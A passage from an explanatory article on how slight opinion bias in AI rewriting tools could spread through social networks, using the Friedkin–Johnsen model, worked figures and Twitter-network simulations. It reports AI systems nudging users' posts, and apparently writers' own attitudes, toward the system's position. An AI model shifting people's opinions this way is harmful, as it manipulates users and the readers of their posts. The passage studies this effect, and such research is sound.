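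The result is more directly relevant to people who use a model to improve their own posts. Someone who accepts a slightly more favourable version of their opinion might also move toward it. But people who ask for a rewrite have already written down their view, so the effect could be weaker than when a model suggests words as they write. The failure of the warnings is a reason to test whether labels on rewriting tools work before relying on them.

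### How a small bias could spread through a network

Even if a rewritten post barely affects one reader, that reader may later write posts that an AI system also rewrites. Tsirtsis and colleagues modeled this process mathematically. They started from the Friedkin–Johnsen model, a standard account of how people in a network influence one another, and placed an AI system between each writer and the readers.

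Opinions range from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). Everyone has a starting opinion and a stubbornness s, which is the weight they continue to give it. In each round, people update their opinions:

new opinion = s × starting opinion + (1 − s) × average opinion in the posts they read

The average can weight some writers more than others. In the simplest version, the AI system changes each post by the linear formula from the section on rewriting, which keeps a share m of the writer's opinion and replaces the rest with v, the system's neutral point.

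Suppose everyone starts at 0.5, with s at 0.2, m at 0.9 and v at 0.7. The first posts express 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.52, so one rewrite moves the expressed opinion by 0.02. Readers then update to 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.52 = 0.516. They write their next posts from this opinion, and the AI system moves those posts toward 0.7 again.

| Round | Opinion people hold | Opinion in their next posts |
|---|---|---|
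| Start | 0.500 | 0.520 |
| 1 | 0.516 | 0.534 |
| 2 | 0.528 | 0.545 |
| 5 | 0.546 | 0.561 |
| 10 | 0.555 | 0.570 |
| Equilibrium | 0.557 | 0.571 |

At equilibrium, the opinion x no longer changes from one round to the next:

x = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × (0.9x + 0.07)

This gives 0.28x = 0.156, so x is about 0.557. The final shift of 0.057 is nearly three times the shift from one rewrite. The value of x stays well below 0.7 because people keep returning to their starting opinion. In the chain of rewrites described earlier, nothing returned the text to its starting point, so it kept moving toward v.

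Tsirtsis and colleagues derive a general formula for the final shift in the average opinion:

final shift = shift from one rewrite × (1 − s) / (s + (1 − s)(1 − m))

It also applies to people with different starting opinions, if they are equally stubborn and each person exerts as much influence in total as they receive. In the example above, everyone holds the same opinion, so the pattern of influence makes no difference.

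The amount of amplification depends heavily on stubbornness. The table keeps the other numbers from the example.

| Stubbornness | Final shift | Compared with one rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 4.7 times |
| 0.2 | 0.057 | 2.9 times |
| 0.3 | 0.038 | 1.9 times |
| 0.5 | 0.018 | 0.9 times |
| 0.8 | 0.005 | 0.2 times |

If people give their starting opinion more than about 47% of the weight, the network reduces the bias instead of amplifying it. The framing experiments on readers don't give a value for s, because they compare the effects of two wordings after a single reading, not how closely people follow the opinions of people around them over time.

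The example also assumes that every post passes through the same AI system and that readers take the altered opinion at face value. The final shift would be 0.033 if the system altered only half the posts, spread evenly across everyone's reading, or if it altered every post but readers absorbed only half of each alteration.

All these figures are calculated rather than observed in people. Earlier experiments support the Friedkin–Johnsen model as an account of ordinary social influence, but they don't show that people respond to AI-altered posts in the same way. The model could also understate the effect, because it keeps starting opinions fixed, while the autocomplete study suggests that using a biased assistant can change writers' own attitudes.

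Tsirtsis and colleagues also ran simulations on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users and 1.7 million follower links. They replaced the linear formula with curves fitted to Gemma 3 12B's rewrites and let only some users adopt the AI system. The average opinion again moved in the direction of the AI system's bias. On abortion, when 60% of users adopted the AI system, the final shift was up to 8.9 times the average bias from one rewrite. The shift was largest when users were almost evenly divided and the AI system favoured the minority.

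The 8.9 is the highest ratio among the combinations of settings the researchers tried, so it isn't a forecast for Twitter. The follower links were real, but they assigned the users' opinions and stubbornness at random. People often follow others who agree with them, and the simulation leaves this out.

Researchers could test the predictions by having small groups discuss an issue online for several rounds. In half the groups, a model told to preserve meaning would rewrite each post before the others saw it. Participants would privately report their opinions after every round. If the gap in opinion between the two sets of groups kept growing after the first round, that would support the predicted amplification.
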